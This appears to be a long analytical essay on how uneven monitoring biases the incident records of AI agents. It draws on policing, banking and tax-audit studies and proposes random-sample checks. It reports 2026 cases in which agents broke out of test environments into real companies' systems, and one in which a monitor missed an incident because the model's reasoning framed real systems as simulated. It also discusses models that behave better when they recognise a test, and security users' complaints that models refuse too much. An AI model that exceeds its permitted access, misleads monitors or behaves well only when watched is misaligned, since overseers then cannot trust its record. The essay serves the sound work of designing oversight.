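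In any one run, luck moves the final share up or down. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40, A's final share falls between about 50 and 69 percent 19 times out of 20. With 6 and 4, the range is 30 to 86 percent, because the first few incidents change the urn much more. The true incident rate affects how fast the share settles but not the distribution of final shares.

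### When one model really is worse

If the rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every check to the worse model. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two areas where police find crime on 10 and 11 percent of visits. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would give the second area 52 percent of them, but the urn eventually gives it 100 percent.

The worse model can take a very long time to catch up, though. If it starts with 40 balls and the better one with 60, it typically needs about 65,000 checks, although luck can change this a lot. At 200 checks a day, the company would spend most of a year monitoring the better model more closely than the worse one, and might well have replaced both versions by then.

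Police records can start out far more lopsided than 60 to 40. Ensign and colleagues compared the Oakland area with the most recorded incidents (609) to a randomly chosen area with seven. Their simulation eventually sent all patrols to the first area, although it should have received only 61 percent of them because its estimated drug use was about 1.6 times as high.

Those data came from Lum and Isaac's *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They gave Oakland's drug crime records to PredPol, a commercial program, and compared its predictions with an estimate of drug use based on public health surveys. PredPol would have sent police mainly to areas they already patrolled heavily and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes that these extra patrols would have found, the predictions moved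 even further from estimated drug use.

This was a simulation, and a field trial in Los Angeles found no such harm. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days when officers followed a computer program's crime predictions with days when they followed maps drawn by police analysts. Which they received was decided at random. The racial mix of arrests didn't differ significantly between the two.

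Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. It is still weak evidence against feedback loops in general, because the analysts also worked from police records, so both sets of maps could have had the same bias. The trial also covered burglary and car crime, which victims often report themselves, whereas police mostly learn about drug crime by looking for it. A company would therefore expect more distortion in its records of agents' minor oversteps than in its records of lost databases.

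### How to correct the count

In Ensign and colleagues' correction, the company draws a second ball whenever a check finds an incident, and records the incident only if the two balls differ in colour. With 60 red balls and 40 black, the company records 40 percent of the incidents it finds from A and 60 percent of those from B. If it finds six from A and four from B, it records 2.4 from each on average, and the urn moves towards an equal split.

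This discards data, but police can use it with software they can't alter, because it only filters the records that go in. A company with its own logs can instead divide incidents by the number of checks, so six incidents in 600 checks and four in 400 both give a rate of 1%.

Both methods assume that a check is equally good at finding harm by either model. Anthropic found a counterexample when it ran new monitors over the records of incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The monitors caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. They missed it because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. A company relying on those monitors could have recorded no harm in that case, and dividing by the number of checks would not have corrected the error.

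Reports from outsiders are another partial remedy, since customers can notice a missing folder whichever model the company is watching. Suppose the company gives these reports the same weight as its own findings, and users report both models' incidents equally reliably. If the two models are equally risky, the split of checks gradually returns from 60–40 to 50–50. If one is twice as risky, it should get 67 percent of the checks but ends up with 73 percent, which is much better than 100 percent. The loop persists because the company's own findings still come disproportionately from the model it checks more.

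Users may not report problems equally across models. They might report a problem in a model that has been in the news but overlook the same problem in another model.

### What if the manager knows about the problem?

The urn model doesn't correct for where checks were made, whereas a person might partly do so. In *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing*, Hübert and Little (2023) modelled a police officer who knows that more patrols find more crime but doesn't adjust enough for it. They call this mistake selection neglect.

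In the paper's main example, one group commits 1.5 times as many crimes as another. An officer who knew this would spend 60 percent of his time on the first group. An officer who only half adjusts for the time he spends watching each group ends up spending 80 percent of it on the first, and thinks that group commits four times as many crimes as the second.

If the two groups offend at the same rate and the officer isn't biased against either, he gradually moves from a 60–40 split back to an equal one. Each time he looks at the figures, he adjusts for some of the extra patrols, so the gap he believes in shrinks. If he made no adjustment, he would stay at 60–40, much as the urn does on average.

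This changes if the officer dislikes one of the groups. Suppose the groups offend equally, but he would give the disliked group 60 percent of his time even if he knew the true rates. With the same halfway adjustment, he gives it 80 percent and sincerely believes it commits about 2.7 times as much crime. A manager who resents a developer's prices could likewise come to sincerely believe that the developer's model is dangerous, and have incident counts to support that belief.

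Hübert and Little also show that the mistake can spread when officers learn from one another's statistics. Companies that share incident reports run the same risk. If one customer checks a model very heavily, others may attribute the long list of incidents to the model rather than to the heavy checking.

This is a theory, and Hübert and Little don't measure how strong selection neglect is among real officers. But they suggest a useful test, which is to give officers accurate figures on a group's crime rate from a source they trust. If officers police the group too heavily because they misjudge that rate, the gap in policing should shrink, and if it doesn't, the heavy policing has another cause.

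### Who found the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that agents had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. How these incidents became known affects how fairly anyone can compare the three companies.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

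OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. One of its teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

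If OpenAI had searched less, the public would still have known about the attack but might have waited longer to learn whose agents were responsible. OpenAI would also have looked better without its later review, which found that its models had accessed a small number of accounts on other services, including some during separate evaluations.

Searching mattered far more in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, the incidents might never have become public.

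Anthropic came across the transcripts of the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. A developer that had never searched, or had stopped after its first search, would have a cleaner public record than Anthropic even if its model were no safer.

A quick look at the logs would probably have found nothing. Irregular, which built the tests, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A developer that read 1,000 runs at random would have had a better than 90 percent chance of seeing no incident. The logs were also full of hacking that the models were supposed to do.

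Google has said much less. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the company confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had accessed three companies' systems in May, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google hasn't said publicly whether it had already found the incidents itself or how many test runs it has searched, so outsiders can't tell whether it would look safer if it had searched less. Its silence did make it look safer, since between 30 July and 18 September a count of these public admissions would have shown three for Anthropic and none for Google.

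Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that Irregular attributes to its tests were largely one problem at one supplier. (The attack on Hugging Face happened in OpenAI's own evaluation.) The shared cause is a good reason not to treat each announcement as independent evidence that another developer's models are unsafe. However, the models didn't all respond to the faulty tests the same way.

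### Looking harder can make the same incident seem worse

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had treated the systems it attacked as part of the simulation in its written reasoning. After weeks of further analysis, Anthropic concluded instead that Claude had read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and had been reckless about causing harm.

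Google's explanation resembles Anthropic's first one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and gave this as its reason for not disclosing it. The company said Gemini stopped in all three cases and "acted appropriately".

One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same session, so stopping once may have been luck. Google hasn't published a comparable analysis, so a customer can't know whether Gemini behaved better than Claude or whether Anthropic examined its model more thoroughly.

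### Do the EU's inquiries punish disclosure?

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. They don't penalise disclosure, because providers received them whether or not they had admitted to an incident.

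Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. If only those two face investigation, other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to look less hard for problems and publish less about them.

But they may have been chosen for reasons other than disclosure. The attack on Hugging Face was unusually serious, and Soares says OpenAI failed to file a report that the AI Act required about a separate incident in May. Punishing that failure would encourage disclosure. Legal experts also disagree about how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing, which makes it harder for developers to know what they must report.

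A developer's incentive to disclose an incident depends on how likely outsiders are to discover it. Suppose they would find one hidden incident in four. A developer that cares only about penalties will then disclose an incident only if the penalty for hiding it is more than four times the penalty for admitting it. Even a large penalty for hiding incidents won't make a developer look for them, because the penalty applies only to incidents the developer has found. To encourage searching, the Commission could ask every developer how many test runs it had searched and how, and treat a failure to search as worse than an incident the developer found and reported.

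### When nobody is watching the trusted model

A company can make the opposite mistake by checking a trusted model so rarely that it doesn't notice the model getting worse. Suppose it gives 9,500 checks to a distrusted model and 500 to a trusted one. An update then doubles the trusted model's incident rate from 1 to 2 percent, while the other stays at 1 percent:

| | Distrusted model | Trusted model |
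|---|---|---|
| Checks | 9,500 | 500 |
| True incident rate | 1% | 2% |
| Incidents found | 95 | 10 |

The trusted model is now twice as risky, but the company has recorded more than nine times as many incidents for the other model. Dividing incidents by checks would reveal the change here, because 500 checks are enough to find ten incidents.

When incidents are rarer, the company may detect a problem too late even if it calculates incident rates correctly. Suppose each model handles 1,000 sessions a day, and the company reviews 200 of the distrusted model's and ten of the trusted model's. If an update leaves the trusted model causing harm in one session out of 1,000, reviewers will take 100 days on average to see the first case, and about 100 incidents will have happened by then. With 200 reviews a day, they would see the first case after about five days.

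Testing before release doesn't always fill this gap. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this serious. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The January incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months. The three-model company could easily overlook a smaller problem for as long, especially in the model nobody has complained about.

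## Can developers or models exploit lighter monitoring?

Developers can exploit lighter monitoring when they supply the evidence used to justify it, and a study of German banks shows how much difference this can make. Users can avoid checks by switching to a model with fewer of them, although the evidence that they do so is mostly anecdotal. A model that behaves better when it detects a test may also get lighter checks than it should, even if nobody planned this.

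### What banks did when they rated their own loans

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so they can absorb losses. From 2007, rules called Basel II let German banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital a loan required. The lower a bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, the less capital it needed.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether this affected the estimates. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, only 45 chose the new approach, because it required an expensive risk management system. Supervisors approved these banks' models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined the capital required for some of its loans but not for others. The banks reported estimates for both.

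The researchers could then compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when a lower estimate would save capital for only one of the banks. The estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than the others.

The loans with lower estimates weren't safer. From 2008 to 2012, banks put the average chance of default at 1.8 percent for loans under the new approach, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of them defaulted each year. For loans still under the old approach, the same banks' estimates were about right or slightly too high. Supervisors didn't see the interest rates, which averaged 8.8 percent for loans under the new approach and 7.9 percent for loans under the old one. The higher rates suggest that the banks knew the loans under the new approach were riskier than they had reported.

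The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so banks saved most by shaving estimates that were already low. Those were also the estimates that turned out furthest from the truth:

| Loans under the new approach, by estimated risk | Actual defaults compared with estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required at actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | About 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
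| Second quarter | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because the lowest estimates include many that are too low by chance. But honest errors should roughly cancel out across all the loans, and these errors didn't. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same firm. Behn and colleagues calculated that accurate estimates would have required the banks to hold €34.7 billion more capital against their unsecured lending, an increase of 76 percent.

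Behn and colleagues think the banks used the discretion the rules gave them. They found no sign that banks cut their estimates for existing loans, which supervisors would probably have noticed, but the errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. When assessing a new borrower, a bank can leave out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about the firm's management.

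A more innocent explanation is that the bank most optimistic about a borrower tends to win its business, so the winning bank's risk estimates will be too low on average even if nobody cheats. Behn and colleagues accept that this may also have happened, but they think the interest rates show that the banks knew about the risk.

### Does a "similarly safe" model create the same temptation?

The EU rule that waives some outside scrutiny for "similarly safe" models likewise lets a developer judge whether its own model qualifies. The developer has to justify this judgement to the AI Office, but such checks can fail. German supervisors examined the banks' models before approving them, and the risk estimates were still too low.

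A developer could exploit lighter monitoring without falsifying anything. Suppose its new model scores the same as the old one on two benchmarks for cyberattacks and slightly higher on a third. The developer has an incentive to decide that the third benchmark isn't relevant or that the gain is too small to matter. If it tests several candidate models and releases one that passes, it will also tend to pick one that passed partly by luck.

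The AI Office can rerun a benchmark, whereas a bank supervisor can't directly observe a firm's chance of default. But bank supervisors eventually had thousands of loans to compare with the estimates of default. The EU rule covers harms so rare that an optimistic judgement could go uncorrected for years.

Developers may also be less tempted than banks were. A bank saved capital on each of many loans, while a developer saves the cost and delay of an outside evaluation and risks its reputation if the model causes a disaster. The Commission has only been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, so it is too early to compare developers' judgements with results.

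In the bank study, estimates were less distorted for the few firms that had a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the two. This is a reason to worry about the EU rule, which waives outside evaluation, among other requirements. The AI Office could also look for an equivalent of the study's interest rates, such as the permissions a developer gives its models inside its own company. Giving a new model fewer permissions than the old one would contradict a report that the two are similarly safe.

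### Smaller models and new names

A developer can't easily get under a computation threshold by misstating how much computation it used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that regulators can estimate a model's training computation in advance and verify it afterwards. But a developer can legally stay below the threshold, for example by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

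The first version of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, covered this case. It defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute used to distill it cost more than $5 million.

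Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed this clause. They also dropped a requirement that other frontier models cost more than $100 million in computation, so the law now covers cheaper models above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Both changes copied California's definition, so they aren't evidence that legislators wanted to help developers avoid the law.

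A developer could train a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and use its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^25. Under the amended text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the small model is probably not a frontier model, even if it can do nearly everything the large one can. The developer still has duties for the large model but doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the small one. If another company trained the small model this way and had never trained a frontier model, it would have no duties under the law. Maldonado warns in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that models with identical capabilities may face different rules for this reason.

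The EU would presume that the small model poses systemic risk, because the EU's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations. The EU also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, which would include the large model's answers. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. But in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the threshold to be the cutoff in practice, because the AI Office lacks the resources to examine every smaller model.

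Developers can also end up below a threshold without trying to avoid it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. At that rate, training a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take a tenth as many in about two and a half years.

Renaming a model doesn't help a developer under these laws, because they are based on computation, but it could help with a customer who keeps records by name. If the three-model company requires extra review after two incidents under one name, a developer can reset the count by renaming the model. If the company counts by version, any update resets the count. Keeping the name of a version with a good record can also help the developer, because the customer then credits that record to the new version.

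New York requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial. California's vetoed 2024 bill would instead have treated a covered model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and otherwise as a derivative of the original. A customer could also ask what has changed since the last version and repeat its own tests, whatever the developer calls the model.

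### Do users move to models with fewer restrictions?

No published study appears to have measured how much work moved between AI models because of a restriction in 2025 or 2026. Some people say they have switched, and some market figures are consistent with switching but have other explanations.

Most of the reports come from computer security. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes researchers switching to open-source models, some of them Chinese, because American models refuse too many requests. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that some teams run open models on their own computers after other models refuse to help. Chris Thompson, who heads the security firm RemoteThreat, said the restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as GLM.

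Refusals aren't the only reason security professionals use local systems. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, another security firm, told the same outlet that his colleagues look for vulnerabilities on local systems to keep the material under their control. An undisclosed vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer verified professionals versions with fewer refusals, which gives some of them less reason to leave, although users complain that the answers are still inconsistent. Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco, which sells security products, argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models slow down security teams during attacks and that companies should depend on them less.

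The market figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers handled 23 percent. The two figures don't cover exactly the same models, and people who use OpenRouter can switch models more easily than most customers.

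Price could explain much of this change. In the 2025 data, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (pieces of text), and open ones cost $0.23. The US developers' traffic kept growing, so much of the shift probably came from new work going to open models rather than existing customers leaving.

*Beyond Code* (2025), however, found no evidence that many programmers switched to GitHub Copilot when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. If many had switched, the ban should have made less difference to projects that Copilot supported well, but it made about the same difference to those projects as to others. Copilot cost money, though, and there were few other choices at the time. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that many users now work with several models at once, which makes it much easier to move a task from one to another.

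If a company requires approvals for a risky model and its staff switch to a safer one, the rule has worked. The danger is that they switch instead to a model that has few checks only because nobody has examined it.

Suppose a model does harm in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and a new check prevents 80 percent of that harm. Some users then move to an unchecked model that does harm in 3 of 1,000 tasks. If a tenth of the work moves, total harm still falls by about half. The check increases total harm only if more than 29 percent of the work moves. If the unchecked model were no riskier than the first model without its check, switching could reduce the check's benefit but could not raise total harm above its original level.

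A uniform rule would stop staff at the three-model company from choosing a model to avoid approvals. But if the rule were strict enough to annoy them, they might use a tool outside the company's control.

### What if a model behaves better when it detects a test?

A model that behaves better when it detects a test isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Its developer may have rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, and so trained it to behave well mostly in those situations.

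Suppose a model never oversteps its instructions when it recognises a test, but does so in 1 percent of the sessions it takes for real work. A company that doesn't know this runs 1,000 tests. The chance that it sees no misbehaviour depends on how many tests the model recognises:

| Tests the model recognises | Tests it takes for real work | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |
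| 80% | 200 | 13% |
| 98% | 20 | 82% |

In the last row, a clean record is almost as likely from this model as from one that always behaves well, so a clean record is very weak evidence of good behaviour. To cut the chance of a clean record to 5 percent, the company would need about 15,000 tests instead of 300. Making the tests harder to recognise would take much less effort.

If the company then rewards the clean record by removing approval prompts, it may also remove one of the signs that made the model careful. The model could then become less careful, like the factory that obeyed the rules only while inspectors visited often, except that the company might never learn of the change.

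A model that thinks nothing is real could also take less care, and so behave worse in tests than in ordinary work. In the incidents at Anthropic, Claude attacked real systems after treating them as part of a simulation. Companies therefore shouldn't assume that tests always make a model look safer than it is.

Logs of ordinary work are better evidence, provided nothing in the session indicates whether somebody will read them. New York's law requires developers to report some cases of a model deceiving them to get around monitoring, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The exception is sensible, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to run those tests, but it means the state may not hear about the problem until it appears in real use.

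### Why are random checks harder to exploit?

In 1999, US airports began using a computer system to pick passengers for closer searches based on their profiles. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) concluded in *Carnival Booth* that the system was less secure than random searches.

A fixed profile treats the same traits the same way each time, so people can learn from experience who gets lighter checks. Random selection prevents this because each selection is independent of earlier ones. If a model does harm in 20 sessions, reviewers who read a random 10 percent of its sessions have only a 12 percent chance of missing all 20, whereas they would miss all 20 if the company exempted the model.

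This is consistent with Meng's case for concentrated checks, because Meng assumed that the culprit didn't know who was on the list. It is an argument against predictable exemptions, but it doesn't rule out checking some models more often than others.

The people most likely to learn the pattern of checks on AI agents are outsiders who plant malicious instructions and developers who know what their customers test. A fixed model version doesn't learn from one session to the next unless its harness gives it a memory. But if a developer trains the next version on work done under the same pattern of checks, that version could learn it.

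Random selection has a weakness of its own, which is that nobody can tell whether officials really chose at random or quietly spared a favourite. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* (2012) describes a way for airport officials to prove it:

1. They choose a secret number and commit to it, so that they can't change it later.
2. They roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number. The sum is the day's key.
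3. A published formula combines the key with each passenger's name to decide who gets searched.
4. At the end of the day, they reveal the secret number so that passengers can check the results.

Passengers can't predict a search without the secret number, and officials can't rig the key because they don't control the dice. A regulator could use the same method to pick which developers' logs to audit. Developers that suspected favouritism could check the draw themselves.

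### Uniform rules can be gamed too

Basel I, which Basel II replaced, was much more uniform. Regulators sorted loans into a few broad groups and required the same share of capital for every loan in a group. Critics soon pointed out that this encouraged banks to pick the riskiest loans in each group, since these earned more interest and required no extra capital.

A uniform test for AI agents would have a similar weakness. If every model has to pass the same published deletion tasks, developers can train on similar tasks, and their models may then pass without becoming more careful with anything else. Having the regulator write the test might not help. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could have solved the banks' problem by supplying the risk models themselves, because banks would have adapted to those models too. They still think simpler rules with less discretion could work better.

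Gaming a test does more damage under a tailored rule, however, because passing the test reduces scrutiny. Suppose a developer trains its model to pass the three-model company's deletion test without making the model any safer in practice. If the company still requires approval for every deletion, a reviewer might stop the next bad one. If passing exempts the model from approvals, the company has removed the check most likely to show that the test was wrong.

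## How could a common minimum be combined with extra checks?

The three-model company doesn't have to choose between treating its models identically and treating each one according to its record. It could combine the two in a scheme with five parts:

- Every model with the same access gets the same minimum checks. For example, no agent may touch customer files without a backup, and a person approves every deletion on a live database. This protects the company when a model with a clean record fails for the first time.
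- Reviewers read a random sample of every model's sessions. This lets the company compare the models fairly and notice when a trusted one gets worse.
- A model gets extra checks if it meets criteria that the company published in advance. This puts reviewers' time where they are likely to find more harm, and stops a manager from singling out whichever model is in the news.
- Both extra checks and relaxed checks expire when the developer changes the model version, because the old record may no longer apply.
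- The developer can see the evidence for a finding and contest it, since the cause of an incident may have been the harness or the user's settings.

The random sample matters most for the other parts, because public incident reports can't replace it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and can't be used to estimate a vendor's risk. Few people report a safeguard that worked, for instance. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point to self-driving cars as an exception, because their operators have to report incidents and researchers can therefore calculate a rate per mile. The company can get a similar rate for its agents by counting all their sessions and checking some at random.

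### Two models checked at different rates

Random checks don't have to be equally frequent. If reviewers read 10 percent of one model's sessions and 1 percent of another's, the company can correct for the difference by weighting each finding by one over its chance of being checked:

estimated incidents = sum of 1/*p* over all incidents found

Here *p* is the probability that reviewers would read that session. If an incident has a 10 percent chance of review, reviewers see it one time in ten and count it as ten incidents when they do, so on average it counts once.

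| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of review | 10% | 1% |
| Incidents found | 50 | 5 |
| Weight of each incident | 10 | 100 |
| Estimated incidents | 500 | 500 |
| Plausible range | 370 to 660 | 160 to 1,170 |

Model A has ten times as many recorded incidents, but the best estimate is that the two models are equally risky. The estimate for Model B is much less certain, because one more recorded incident would raise it by 100. If the company needs to know which model is safer, it has to read more of B's sessions.

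When every session of a model has the same chance of review, weighting gives the same rate as dividing incidents by checks. The weights matter when reviewers concentrate on some of a model's work. Suppose they read 10 percent of the third model's 10,000 sessions that involve deletions, and 1 percent of its other 90,000. They find 20 incidents in the first group and one in the second. Dividing 21 incidents by 1,900 reviews gives a rate of 1.1 percent. The weighted estimate is 200 plus 100 incidents in 100,000 sessions, or 0.3 percent. The unweighted rate is higher because the riskiest tenth of the work makes up more than half of the reviews.

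The company has to record each session's chance of review when it draws the sample, and no chance can be zero. If it exempts a model completely, it will have no reviewed sessions from that model to weight.

### What random tax audits revealed

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already uses both kinds of check. Most of its audits target tax returns in which it suspects a problem, but about 2 percent are random and cover nearly every line of the return. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used the random audits to examine the targeted ones.

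The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They had data on 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,627 targeted audits. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

Targeted audits couldn't show whether Black taxpayers owed more unpaid tax, because they reveal nothing about people the IRS left alone. For that, the researchers turned to 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They concentrated on people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes, where most of the disparity arose:

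| How the IRS picks claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By true unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The last two rows are simulations with the same total number of audits. The IRS can't know the true amounts in advance, but it could use predictions of them, which also reverse the disparity.

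The IRS's selection process doesn't use race. Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the gap to the agency's focus on wrongly claimed credits rather than unpaid tax in general. Black claimants were more likely to claim a child they weren't entitled to, but the largest sums came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income also cost the IRS more, about $370 compared with $23 for other claimants.

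A company could easily do something similar with its agents. Because deletions are easy for reviewers to spot, the company might focus its checks on them and conclude that the model that deletes most is the most dangerous, even if another model's flawed code costs far more to repair. Reviewers could discover this by reading randomly chosen sessions in full and looking for any kind of harm.

### Can the same audits do both jobs?

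The IRS keeps its random and targeted audits separate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency on a method that combines them:

1. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method sorts the returns into groups by predicted amount and gives the higher groups a greater chance of an audit.
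3. It draws returns at random within each group, so every return keeps some chance of selection.
4. After the audits, it weights each result by one over that chance to estimate the average for all taxpayers.

The researchers tested this on past random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited tax returns as the whole population. Each year the method could pick 600 of more than 10,000 returns.

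| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Combined | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

The combined method found more than three times as much money as random audits, and the difference between it and pure targeting could be due to chance. Its average error was 0.4 percent because errors in different runs of the simulation largely cancelled out. The estimates had a standard deviation of 31 percent, about twice that of random audits, so any one estimate could be far off. The company could reduce this variation by accepting slightly less efficient targeting. One setting of the combined method found $40.5 million and lowered the standard deviation to about 25 percent.

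Harmful actions by an agent are also much rarer than mistakes on tax returns. Nearly half of the purely random audits found at least $200 in unpaid tax. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, reviewing 600 sessions will usually turn up one case or none, which is too few for any weighting to produce a precise estimate.

### Checking what the current estimate would skip

Pure targeting can also leave a mistaken belief in place, because nobody collects the evidence that would correct it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies this in a model where unprejudiced firms hire one worker at a time and share what they learn. If the first few workers from a minority group happen to do badly, firms underestimate the group and stop hiring from it. They then get no more data about it, so the mistake can last forever, even if both groups are equally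 skilled.

When each group supplies one candidate per job, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that a firm hires the underestimated minority candidate and learns from the result. But when the majority supplies many more candidates, at least one of them nearly always looks better, and there is a substantial probability that firms never hire from the minority again.

Komiyama and Noda propose judging each candidate by the highest skill level consistent with the data. This rates candidates more generously when firms know little about their group, and firms receive a subsidy to encourage them to hire from these groups until there are enough data. They also tested a rule requiring firms to interview at least one candidate from each group. The rule corrected the underestimation, but it could exclude better majority candidates from interviews, so it worked best as a temporary measure.

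The three-model company could fall into this trap directly if it stopped giving a model work after one bad week. When I apply the idea to checks, I am extending the result to a different problem, so that step needs more care.

A risky model that gets lucky in its first few reviews looks safe, so reviewers stop checking it. The company can avoid this by sending its next reviews to the model whose incident rate could plausibly be highest, even if its estimated rate is low. A model with 20 incidents in 1,000 reviews has an estimated rate of 2 percent, and its true rate is probably below 2.9 percent. A new model with no incidents in 30 reviews has an estimated rate of zero, but by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 10 percent. The new model should therefore get the next reviews. Once it has had a little over 100 reviews in total without an incident, its upper limit falls below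 the other model's and it no longer gets priority.

Reviewers can also look for kinds of work they have not seen the model do. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that adds a limited number of tests to an agent's existing logs, chosen so the combined evidence better matches how the agent is used. This gave better estimates of performance than the logs alone. If a model has only drafted emails, for example, the company would add test deletions before giving it access to a database.

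### A trigger that follows behaviour

Extra checks can depend on what an agent is doing instead of which model it runs on. In Claude Code's auto mode, if a classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can't change these thresholds.

The two counts catch different patterns. An agent that keeps retrying a forbidden action soon reaches three blocks in a row. One that mixes forbidden actions with harmless ones may never reach three in a row, but it can still reach 20 in total. A single block would be too sensitive a trigger. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include at least one.

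At the classifier's published false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 false alarms, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. But false alarms come in clusters, and Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The trigger is therefore a reason to review a session, not proof that the agent misbehaved.

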